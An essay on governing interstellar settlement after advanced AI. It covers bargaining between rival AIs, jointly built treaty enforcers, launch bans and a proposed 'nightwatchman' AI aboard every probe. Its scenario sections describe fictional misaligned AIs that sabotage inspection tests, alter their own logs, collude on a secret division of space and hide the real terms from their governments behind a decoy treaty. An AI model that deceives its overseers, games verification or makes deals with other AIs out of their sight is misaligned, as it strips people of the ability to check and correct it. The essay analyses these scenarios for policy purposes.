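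The same reasoning explains why the two misaligned AIs in Veld's story get three quarters of space although they would probably lose a war. Elara-3 dislikes risk and cares about the people who would die, so war would be far worse for it than for them. If it had a 60 percent chance of winning and were neutral about risk, it would accept a quarter of space only if it considered the harm from war at least as bad as losing 35 percent of everything at stake. An AI that cares about human lives may therefore get a worse deal than one that doesn't.

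### How two AIs could merge their goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses unification by treaty and argues that rivals could gain a great deal from sharing space instead of fighting over it, especially if a limited amount would satisfy them. The obstacle is making sure everyone complies. AI should improve inspections, but it should also make cheating easier to hide, because digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical evidence. One solution is for the parties to build an AI to enforce the treaty. If nobody could defy it, that AI would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it did nothing else.

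The two AIs could instead build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. If U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each of them, the successor maximises

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

The weight w depends on how strong the two AI systems are when they bargain. The economist John Harsanyi's work on combining a group's preferences suggests this approach.

A weight of 0.6 doesn't necessarily give A 60 percent of the stars. If each AI values every additional star equally, moving a star from B to A always adds 0.6 to the weighted total and subtracts 0.4, so the successor gives A everything. B would never agree to this. If each AI cares less about additional stars the more it has, the successor will divide them between the two. With logarithmic preferences, A's share is exactly w. The AIs could also write a fixed division into the successor's goals, or toss a weighted coin and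 build a successor that serves only the winner. The coin toss gives each AI the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction, but an AI that dislikes risk would prefer to split the stars.

Merging works best when the two sides want different things. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens to Earth, but the Americans care a great deal. A successor can therefore give Earth to the Americans and distant resources to DeepCent-2, which leaves both better off than if they divided everything equally.

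Another difficulty arises if the parties disagree about the facts. The central result of *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) is that a fixed mixture is unsuitable in that case, so the priorities should shift as evidence comes in. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and then something happens that A thought 80 percent likely and B only 20 percent. The successor's weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Both might accept this rule in advance, since each expects its own predictions to be better.

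All of this is easier for an AI with an explicit list of goals. Today's AIs are trained neural networks, and nobody can simply read their goals and average them. The enforcer in the slowdown ending has a simpler job, because its highest priority is to uphold a treaty, whatever orders it gets later. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if people learn how to align a superintelligence with a written specification, they can also align one with a treaty, but that first step is the hardest part of the problem.

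### Whether the AIs could check each other

The AI 2027 scenarios give reason to doubt that AIs would be better than governments at proving their intentions, even though one AI could show another its code. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them access to the model. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged the tests.

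In Veld's story, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other for a week, with access to each other's memories and activity logs. They run hundreds of tests. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already altered its logs, and it casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous. Even an honest inspection would cover only one copy of an AI, and its owner could be running a different version elsewhere.

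Designing a successor together avoids part of this problem, because neither side has to trust the other's existing AI. They need to trust only the new one, which both can watch being built. The joint design could also help with private information, because B could agree to a rule that gives A a larger share if A reveals a weapon that would have improved its chances in a war. If Japan and Russia had been able to make such an agreement, Japan could have revealed its strength without losing the benefit.

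The weaker AI would still have to worry that the stronger one had hidden a flaw in the design that the weaker one couldn't find. Even the AIs in Veld's story are only fairly certain that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1's goals. Rivals could therefore build a trusted joint enforcer in principle, but they may not be able to do so by the time they first need it.

### Whether people would be bound

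A promise between two AIs doesn't by itself bind the people who control the weapons, factories and launch sites. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 enforces the deal. Once it runs on a large majority of the chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "tough civil war" at home.

The bargain could keep the peace, but most people never agree to the real terms. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy treaty. In a summary, the AI Futures Project calls the bargain favourable to the United States, which gives up some resources in deep space in return for the Chinese AI's cooperation. China's government is overthrown in a coup. In Veld's version, the division of space is kept secret from everyone except the highest levels of the American government.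 In the race ending, neither government knows the real terms it has accepted.

The White House could try to warn China's leaders by making its case under an AI lie detector. But China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged one built in China, so China's leaders could hardly use either to check DeepCent-2's advice.

This problem would be much smaller if the AIs on both sides were aligned, because each could report the terms honestly and wait for its government's approval. But approval might take years. In the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss several agreements in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither fully trusts the verification technology. The AIs' deal succeeds partly because both governments rely on the AIs for advice by then.

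Countries outside the deal would be harder to bind. A country with its own launcher and a working replicator could still send a probe even if every chip in the United States and China were replaced.

### How much time fast negotiation saves

In the slowdown ending, the AIs agree on terms within a month, but replacing the chips takes several more months. Veld estimates that the replacement would take nearly a year, because factories must make new chips that can run only Consensus-1. If human diplomats needed two years to negotiate and replacing the chips took another year, reaching terms within a month would cut the process from three years to about one. Speeding up the talks further would save at most another month.

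The deal is weakest while the replacement is under way. Suppose military strength depends on the number of chips, one side has R times as many as the other, and both have replaced a fraction f. If the stronger side breaks the deal, it has to fight its own treaty-bound chips as well as all of its rival's. It still has the advantage until

f = (R − 1) / (2R)

By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has taken over most of the computing power of its American rivals and has five times as much as DeepCent. If that ratio still held when the replacement began, the United States could break the deal and expect to win until 40 percent of the chips had been replaced. However large the ratio R is, this threshold stays below half. Kokotajlo and colleagues have both countries replace their chips at the same pace, but the weaker side would be safer if the stronger one went first. They also suggest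 replacing the most important chips early. Neither side would have to find every hidden data centre, because the treaty-bound AIs would search for any that were missed.

A year-long replacement fits easily into an interval of 10 to 20 years, and could fit into one of two to five years if the rivals started almost immediately. But in the worked example, A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9 within a year. If installing the enforcer took that long, B would still have to decide whether to fight or launch before the enforcer was ready.

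Veld proposes freezing the balance of power in the meantime. Governments would shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody could train a stronger AI. This would throw the economy into disarray. Inspectors could check the shutdown by visiting data centres, but they would also have to watch launch sites in case somebody had already built a probe.

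## Controlling departures: a ban, or an enforcer aboard every probe

A joint enforcer like Consensus-1 takes over most of the computers, and in effect the armies, of both rivals. Authority over who leaves the solar system is a much smaller power, but it might be enough to prevent a lawless settlement of space. Whoever held it could forbid interstellar settlement altogether, as Robin Hanson expects a future world government to do. Or they could let probes leave only if each carries an AI able to enforce a few laws wherever it lands, as Forethought proposed in August 2026.

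### Why a world government might want a ban

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks much stronger global governance is likely over the coming centuries. Like Bostrom, he extrapolates from the long growth in the size of human societies, and he adds that many norms are already global even though each country enforces them through its own laws. He also sees little public appetite for less government, citing most people's reluctance to give up the war on drugs even after decades of failure.

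He expects a world government to manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of our descendants' values away from ours. These problems should become more pressing once artificial life dominates the population, because natural selection will then work much faster. Independent colonies could undo all the government's solutions, since their populations could explode, their values could drift, and their businesses could outcompete those at home. The colonies would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

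In the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Aliens*, the philosopher Agnes Callard asks Hanson why colonists too far away to control would still be competitors. He answers that the settlements behind the advancing frontier keep growing, and some of their people may come back. They might have better weapons or want resources that the home system has been saving. Hanson sees no such problem inside the solar system, where a central government can still reach everyone and there is room for centuries of growth. A government could therefore tell would-be colonists "No, you can't go" without giving up growth at home.

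Hanson would prefer expansion, but some of his readers point out that powerful states have chosen to stop expanding before. One reader of Overcoming Bias says Rome stopped at its height because conquest produced rich, popular generals who threatened the emperor. Ming China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, then ended the voyages and moved many communities away from the coast. Both cases fit Hanson's point about rulers protecting their status. China's case also shows the limits of stopping alone, since its withdrawal did not keep Portuguese ships out of the Indian Ocean later that century.

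### One escape is enough

A ban on colonies has what Hanson calls a single failure problem. If one group escapes and its descendants keep expanding, the ban has failed, no matter how many others the government stopped. The same reasoning appears in debates about the Fermi paradox, where one civilisation with probes is enough to fill the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that a wave of probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star in the galaxy within two billion years.

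A simple model shows how much the length of the ban matters. Suppose n groups are able to launch, and each has a chance q per year of getting a probe away. The chance that the ban holds for T years is about

P = e^(−nqT)

If each of a hundred groups has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the ban in any given year, the ban has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. In reality the number of groups would also grow, because a richer civilisation contains more groups that can afford a launch. The ban would be easiest to enforce at the beginning, when a launcher is still a huge project that few could build.

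Inspectors would also need to distinguish self-replicating probes from other probes. Breakthrough Starshot, a concept Haqq-Misra describes, would use a laser to send hundreds to thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri. These could not copy themselves, so a ban could safely exempt them. But the replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weighs only 30 grams, so inspectors could not assume that a small payload was harmless.

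### Whether a lasting ban requires a tyranny

One of Hanson's readers compares the ban to North Korea's limits on emigration, which are the strictest in the world, yet thousands of people still leave each year. The reader asks what kind of "supertyranny" it would take to keep that number at zero forever. The comparison overstates the difficulty at first, because a person can walk across a border but a probe needs a working replicator and a launcher. It becomes more accurate as technology improves and small groups can build both in secret.

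*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* adds a moral objection. The paper responds to the philosopher Torres, who had argued that colonists would evolve into different species and live in perpetual conflict. It argues that if diversity leads to war, the same argument applies on Earth, where minds will also diversify and enemies are much easier to reach. Anyone who accepts the argument would have to suppress diversity everywhere. The paper attributes history's worst atrocities to attempts to impose uniformity, and a footnote suggests that all realistic singletons might be repugnant for the same reason.

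This is a strong objection to a permanent ban meant to preserve one way of life. It is much weaker against a ban lasting a few decades while people agree on rules for settlement, because nobody would lose the chance to live differently in the meantime. But officials who can stop every launch can also use that power to trap dissidents. Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, values outer space for its "limitless possibility for escape from world politics".

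A permanent ban could also leave the galaxy to another civilisation. Hanson accepts that a civilisation that stayed home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded, but he doubts that a danger perhaps a billion years away would influence many governments.

Hanson's prediction helps little here, mainly because of its timetable. He assumes that a strong world government will already exist when fast interstellar travel becomes possible, which he expects within the next few centuries. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the first launch follows 10 to 20 years later, the slow trend towards larger governments will have had almost no time to continue. The ban would have to come from today's governments or from AIs they build. They might share Hanson's reasons for wanting a ban, but they would not have the authority he assumes.

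A government that wanted to enforce a ban in other star systems would also have to control its enforcers, who would themselves have left home. In Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson speculates about aliens that might have come to stop humanity from expanding. To keep the expedition under control, their home government would give it a simple strategy and very little discretion. Forethought's proposal takes a similar approach with an AI.

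### How the nightwatchman would work

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people, and does nothing else. A supplement to *AI 2040* mentions in passing that probes could carry an AI of this kind. Forethought develops the idea into a proposal with five main parts:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent enforcer, called a nightwatchman. Launches may have to wait until people have thought carefully about its design and rules. They might even wait until technology is close to its final limits, so that the designers know which dangers to guard against.
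2. The nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the colony. It may have to monitor the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or is unable to interfere with it.
3. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, or in breach of rules against wasteful racing.
4. The nightwatchman prevents a short list of prohibited activities, probably by checking how people use computers and other resources. In everything else, the colonists govern themselves.
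5. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

Settlers in different systems could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them. Forethought is less sure about letting nightwatchmen collect taxes for public goods, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

A nightwatchman's advantage over the colony would be easiest to establish at the start. A new colony consists of whatever the probe brought, so a nightwatchman that controls the replicator controls every factory from the first one onwards. The nightwatchman would add little weight, because a self-replicating probe already needs an advanced AI. Keeping the advantage would be much harder, since the colonists might eventually have the full energy of a star and billions of years to look for a weakness.

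### The harms it is meant to prevent

If defence is easier than attack between stars, most colonies could live safely without a common government. Forethought argues for nightwatchmen because of three harms that even strong defences would not prevent.

One is the wasteful race for territory that Hanson modelled. Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be, because it is unclear how quickly anyone could use up a star's energy to launch probes. Another is a disaster that spreads from one colony to all the others. The usual example is false vacuum decay, in which empty space would change to a more stable state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying every particle it reached. The last is suffering on an enormous scale inside a single colony, whose good defences would keep out anyone who wanted to stop it.

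A distant government could punish these harms only after they had happened. By the time a force arrived, a racer would hold the territory and a cruel colony's victims would already have suffered. After vacuum decay, neither the offenders nor the government would survive. Signals between stars take years, whereas historical empires could hold together with delays of up to about three months, according to Kevin Kohler (cited by Forethought).

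Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that a civilisation with the most advanced possible technology could trigger it deliberately. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* dismisses such claims as pure speculation. It also calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way by force would require converting more than 3,000 Sun-sized stars completely into energy. That energy requirement is a good reason not to worry about ordinary galaxy-destroying weapons, but it has little bearing on vacuum decay, which would spread by itself once triggered.

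### The reliability problem

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be 100 percent reliable. A footnote relaxes this slightly, so that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. If there are N settled systems, and each nightwatchman independently has a probability p of ever failing, then

P(no failure) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

With a billion systems and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each, the expected number of failures is one. The chance of none is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. The table shows how much reliability a larger civilisation would need.

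| Chance that each nightwatchman ever fails | No failures among 1 billion systems | No failures among 100 billion systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 99.99% | 99% |

A hundred billion systems is roughly one galaxy. If settlers reached all 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest plan, and each had 100 billion stars, a 99 percent chance of no failures would require p to be about 2 × 10^−23.

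These are also probabilities over a nightwatchman's whole life, which may last billions of years. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Stone, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that 100 billion settled systems would together go through 100 billion centuries of risk every century. If each nightwatchman had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per century, about a hundred would fail every century.

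Such numbers are less daunting if the failures are independent. If each colony had three separate nightwatchmen, any one of which could stop a crime, and each had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of ever failing, the chance of all three failing would be 10^−24. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification) could make the system reliable enough. Backups work well against random faults, such as radiation damage, but do little against a design mistake that every copy shares.

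A failure also might not lead to disaster. If only one failure in a thousand led to a harm that spread, p could be a thousand times higher for the same risk of disaster. Racing would be dangerous mainly while unclaimed territory remained, because once nightwatchmen guarded every reachable system, an outlaw's probes would have nowhere to settle. Vacuum decay would stay dangerous for much longer.

Before then, an outlaw could be hard to beat. If the law limited how much energy settlers could use for speed, the probes of an outlaw that ignored the limit might claim new stars faster than anyone else's. The rules would probably need an exception that let law-abiding colonies race against a known outlaw.

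### Identical or varied designs

If all the nightwatchmen are identical, one bug could disable them everywhere or turn them against the colonies they control. Varied designs would avoid this, but each additional design is another chance for a mistake, and one colony without a working nightwatchman might destroy the rest.

Suppose every design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the colonies are unprotected. With ten designs, each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6 percent, while the chance that all ten are flawed falls to 10^−20.

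Whether one design or ten is better depends on the harm. For vacuum decay, where a single unprotected colony could be fatal, one design is safer. For suffering inside colonies, both arrangements leave 1 percent of colonies unprotected on average, but ten designs almost rule out a failure everywhere at once. Stone similarly argues that if all colonies ran the same program, they would do roughly the same thing, so the probability of a galactic catastrophe would be close to either zero or one.

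Putting several designs aboard every probe might be better than spreading them across colonies. If any one of three could block a prohibited act, all three would have to be flawed for a crime to go unnoticed, a chance of one in a million in this example. But any of the three might also forbid something harmless by mistake. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for a similar AI on Earth, suggests dividing the work instead. One system would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the nightwatchman's powers, and a third would act. This protects people better against abuse, though a fault in any of the three could prevent a necessary response.

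All these calculations assume independence, which is probably too generous, because the same researchers, or the same AIs, might design every version and overlook the same mistake. Stone suggests there may be an ideal number of independent colonies, large enough to survive local disasters but small enough to monitor. Settling fewer systems would lower the risk without requiring better machines, but would leave much of space unused.

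### Lock-in, surveillance and proof

Forethought's first objection to its own proposal is that bad rules could become permanent. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress. But if they are too narrow, criminals will find loopholes, and if they are too easy to change, criminals may rewrite them. Forethought believes its plan may still be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe. It compares the plan with giving every star system to a wise AI that makes all the important decisions.

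Updates create a security risk, because anyone who could forge one might gain control of every colony that received it. Stone calls a central source of updates a dangerous single point of failure. Forethought expects humanity to learn most of the relevant physics before it leaves the solar system, in which case safety updates would rarely be needed and the designers could make the rules very hard to change. Frequent votes would be impractical anyway, since collecting ballots from across the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years.

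Surveillance is another drawback. A nightwatchman has to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or weaken its control, and Forethought thinks this might require watching every large industrial facility. The level of surveillance could depend on the crime. It could be light for tax avoidance, since a few people avoiding taxes would do little harm, but it would have to be extremely thorough for attempts to trigger vacuum decay. The suffering of digital minds might be harder to detect than either. A nightwatchman could watch only the largest computers, where suffering on an astronomical scale would have to take place, and leave smaller cruelties to local law.

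An AI might be a more discreet inspector than a person. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that people can't unlearn what they see during a search, but everything an AI saw could be erased except its report on the crime. Another commenter replies that people would have no reason to believe the searches were so limited, and that once they were normal, officials would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

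Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people have settled every reachable system, ideally once cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Most of the lives in the universe's history might be lived after that point, free of surveillance, though nobody would then prevent suffering inside a colony.

This all depends on proving that a nightwatchman will enforce the agreed rules and do nothing else. Forethought thinks provably secure AI with a precisely defined remit will probably be possible eventually, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal otherwise. A commenter on the Earth-based version of the proposal doubts it will ever be possible, because every successful AI so far is a network of billions of numbers that only probably behaves as its makers want, and because neither ethics nor intelligence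 can be reduced to simple rules.

A proof would also cover only the rules as written, and some rules are much easier to write than others. "No spacecraft above this speed may leave without a copy of the nightwatchman" refers to things that instruments can measure, whereas "No astronomical suffering" depends on which minds can suffer and how much, which nobody knows how to measure. Forethought's condition is therefore easiest to meet for a nightwatchman that controls only launches and the most dangerous physics experiments, but that version would not protect a colony's victims.

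### Whether the nightwatchmen would be a singleton

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a moral code whose followers enforce it on everyone else, so the nightwatchmen could qualify even though they would be scattered across the galaxy and unable to consult one another quickly. Each would follow the same code, and no one in its colony could defeat the nightwatchman. Together they would control who may settle where, and perhaps taxation, two of the powers Bostrom mentions. They would not need to consult one another, because people at home would have made the main decisions before launch.

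By this standard the nightwatchmen would form a singleton, although one that interferes much less in people's lives than most governments do. It could break up if updates reached only some colonies, or if different designs interpreted the same rule differently. Once the galaxies had drifted out of contact, any nightwatchmen still running would be many separate singletons.

Forethought argues that every inhabited star system needs an authority that nobody can challenge. That includes the solar system, which its proposal for departing probes doesn't fully address. A reckless group here could trigger vacuum decay as easily as one near another star. Controlling launches alone would require less than a singleton on Earth, but full protection against the harms Forethought describes would require one.

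### Who could impose the rule

According to Forethought, the nightwatchman must be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a space race or cause a galactic disaster, because outlaws might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. Nobody knows how capable a probe would have to be to do either, so a cautious rule would cover every fast probe that might carry a replicator.

The rule would therefore probably have to start as a temporary ban on launching self-replicating probes. Governments could agree to one long before anyone knew how to build a nightwatchman or had settled its rules. In the simple model of escapes, a 20-year ban has a reasonable chance of holding. A ban that lasts until technology is close to its limits is less likely to hold, since that might take centuries.

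*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent peacekeeper on Earth that could enforce the ban. The United States and China would agree on its duties, build it together, and let each other verify that it had no hidden loyalties. It would prevent wars, block competing superintelligences, and stop any country from claiming space too early. If Singapore bought a large part of the universe and tried to send probes there, for example, the peacekeeper would stop them. In the paper's analogy, such a purchase is like an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up its parts of Canada in return for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because the powers of 1700 didn't know what they were giving up and couldn't speak for their descendants.

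One commenter calls the ban on early claims unnecessary because other countries would ignore such claims, as they ignored the treaty that divided the Americas between Spain and Portugal. That is true of claims on paper, but a self-replicating probe would take possession of the territory, and its colony might be able to defend it.

Another commenter raises a more serious difficulty. Negotiations depend on what each side could do if talks failed. For unclaimed space, it is hard to say what that fallback should be once both war and early settlement are forbidden. A country might reject a peacekeeper that left it worse off than having no agreement. The loss would matter most to the country with the best rockets, which would give up the chance to arrive first.

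If the two countries couldn't trust a joint AI, under the proposal each could build its own, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. The proposal doesn't specify what would happen if the two AIs disagreed, for instance over an invasion of Taiwan. Launches are an easier case, because the countries could agree that no probe leaves unless both AIs approve. A disagreement would then only delay the launch. Even without a superintelligence, human inspectors could apply the same rule to a small number of launch sites.

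A rule like this would build on governments' existing duty under the Outer Space Treaty to supervise their companies. It might also avoid some of the resistance that Haqq-Misra expects to any new international body with jurisdiction over space, because each country would still license its own launches and would only have to let the other side inspect the payloads. But the United States and China would have to persuade every other country able to build a launcher to accept inspections, or be prepared to stop its launches by force, because under Hanson's single failure problem, one lax territory with a working launcher would defeat the rule. The rule would therefore fail under the arrangement one commenter prefers as a protection against global tyranny, in which several peacekeepers have separate territories and some are lax enough to let people leave for space.
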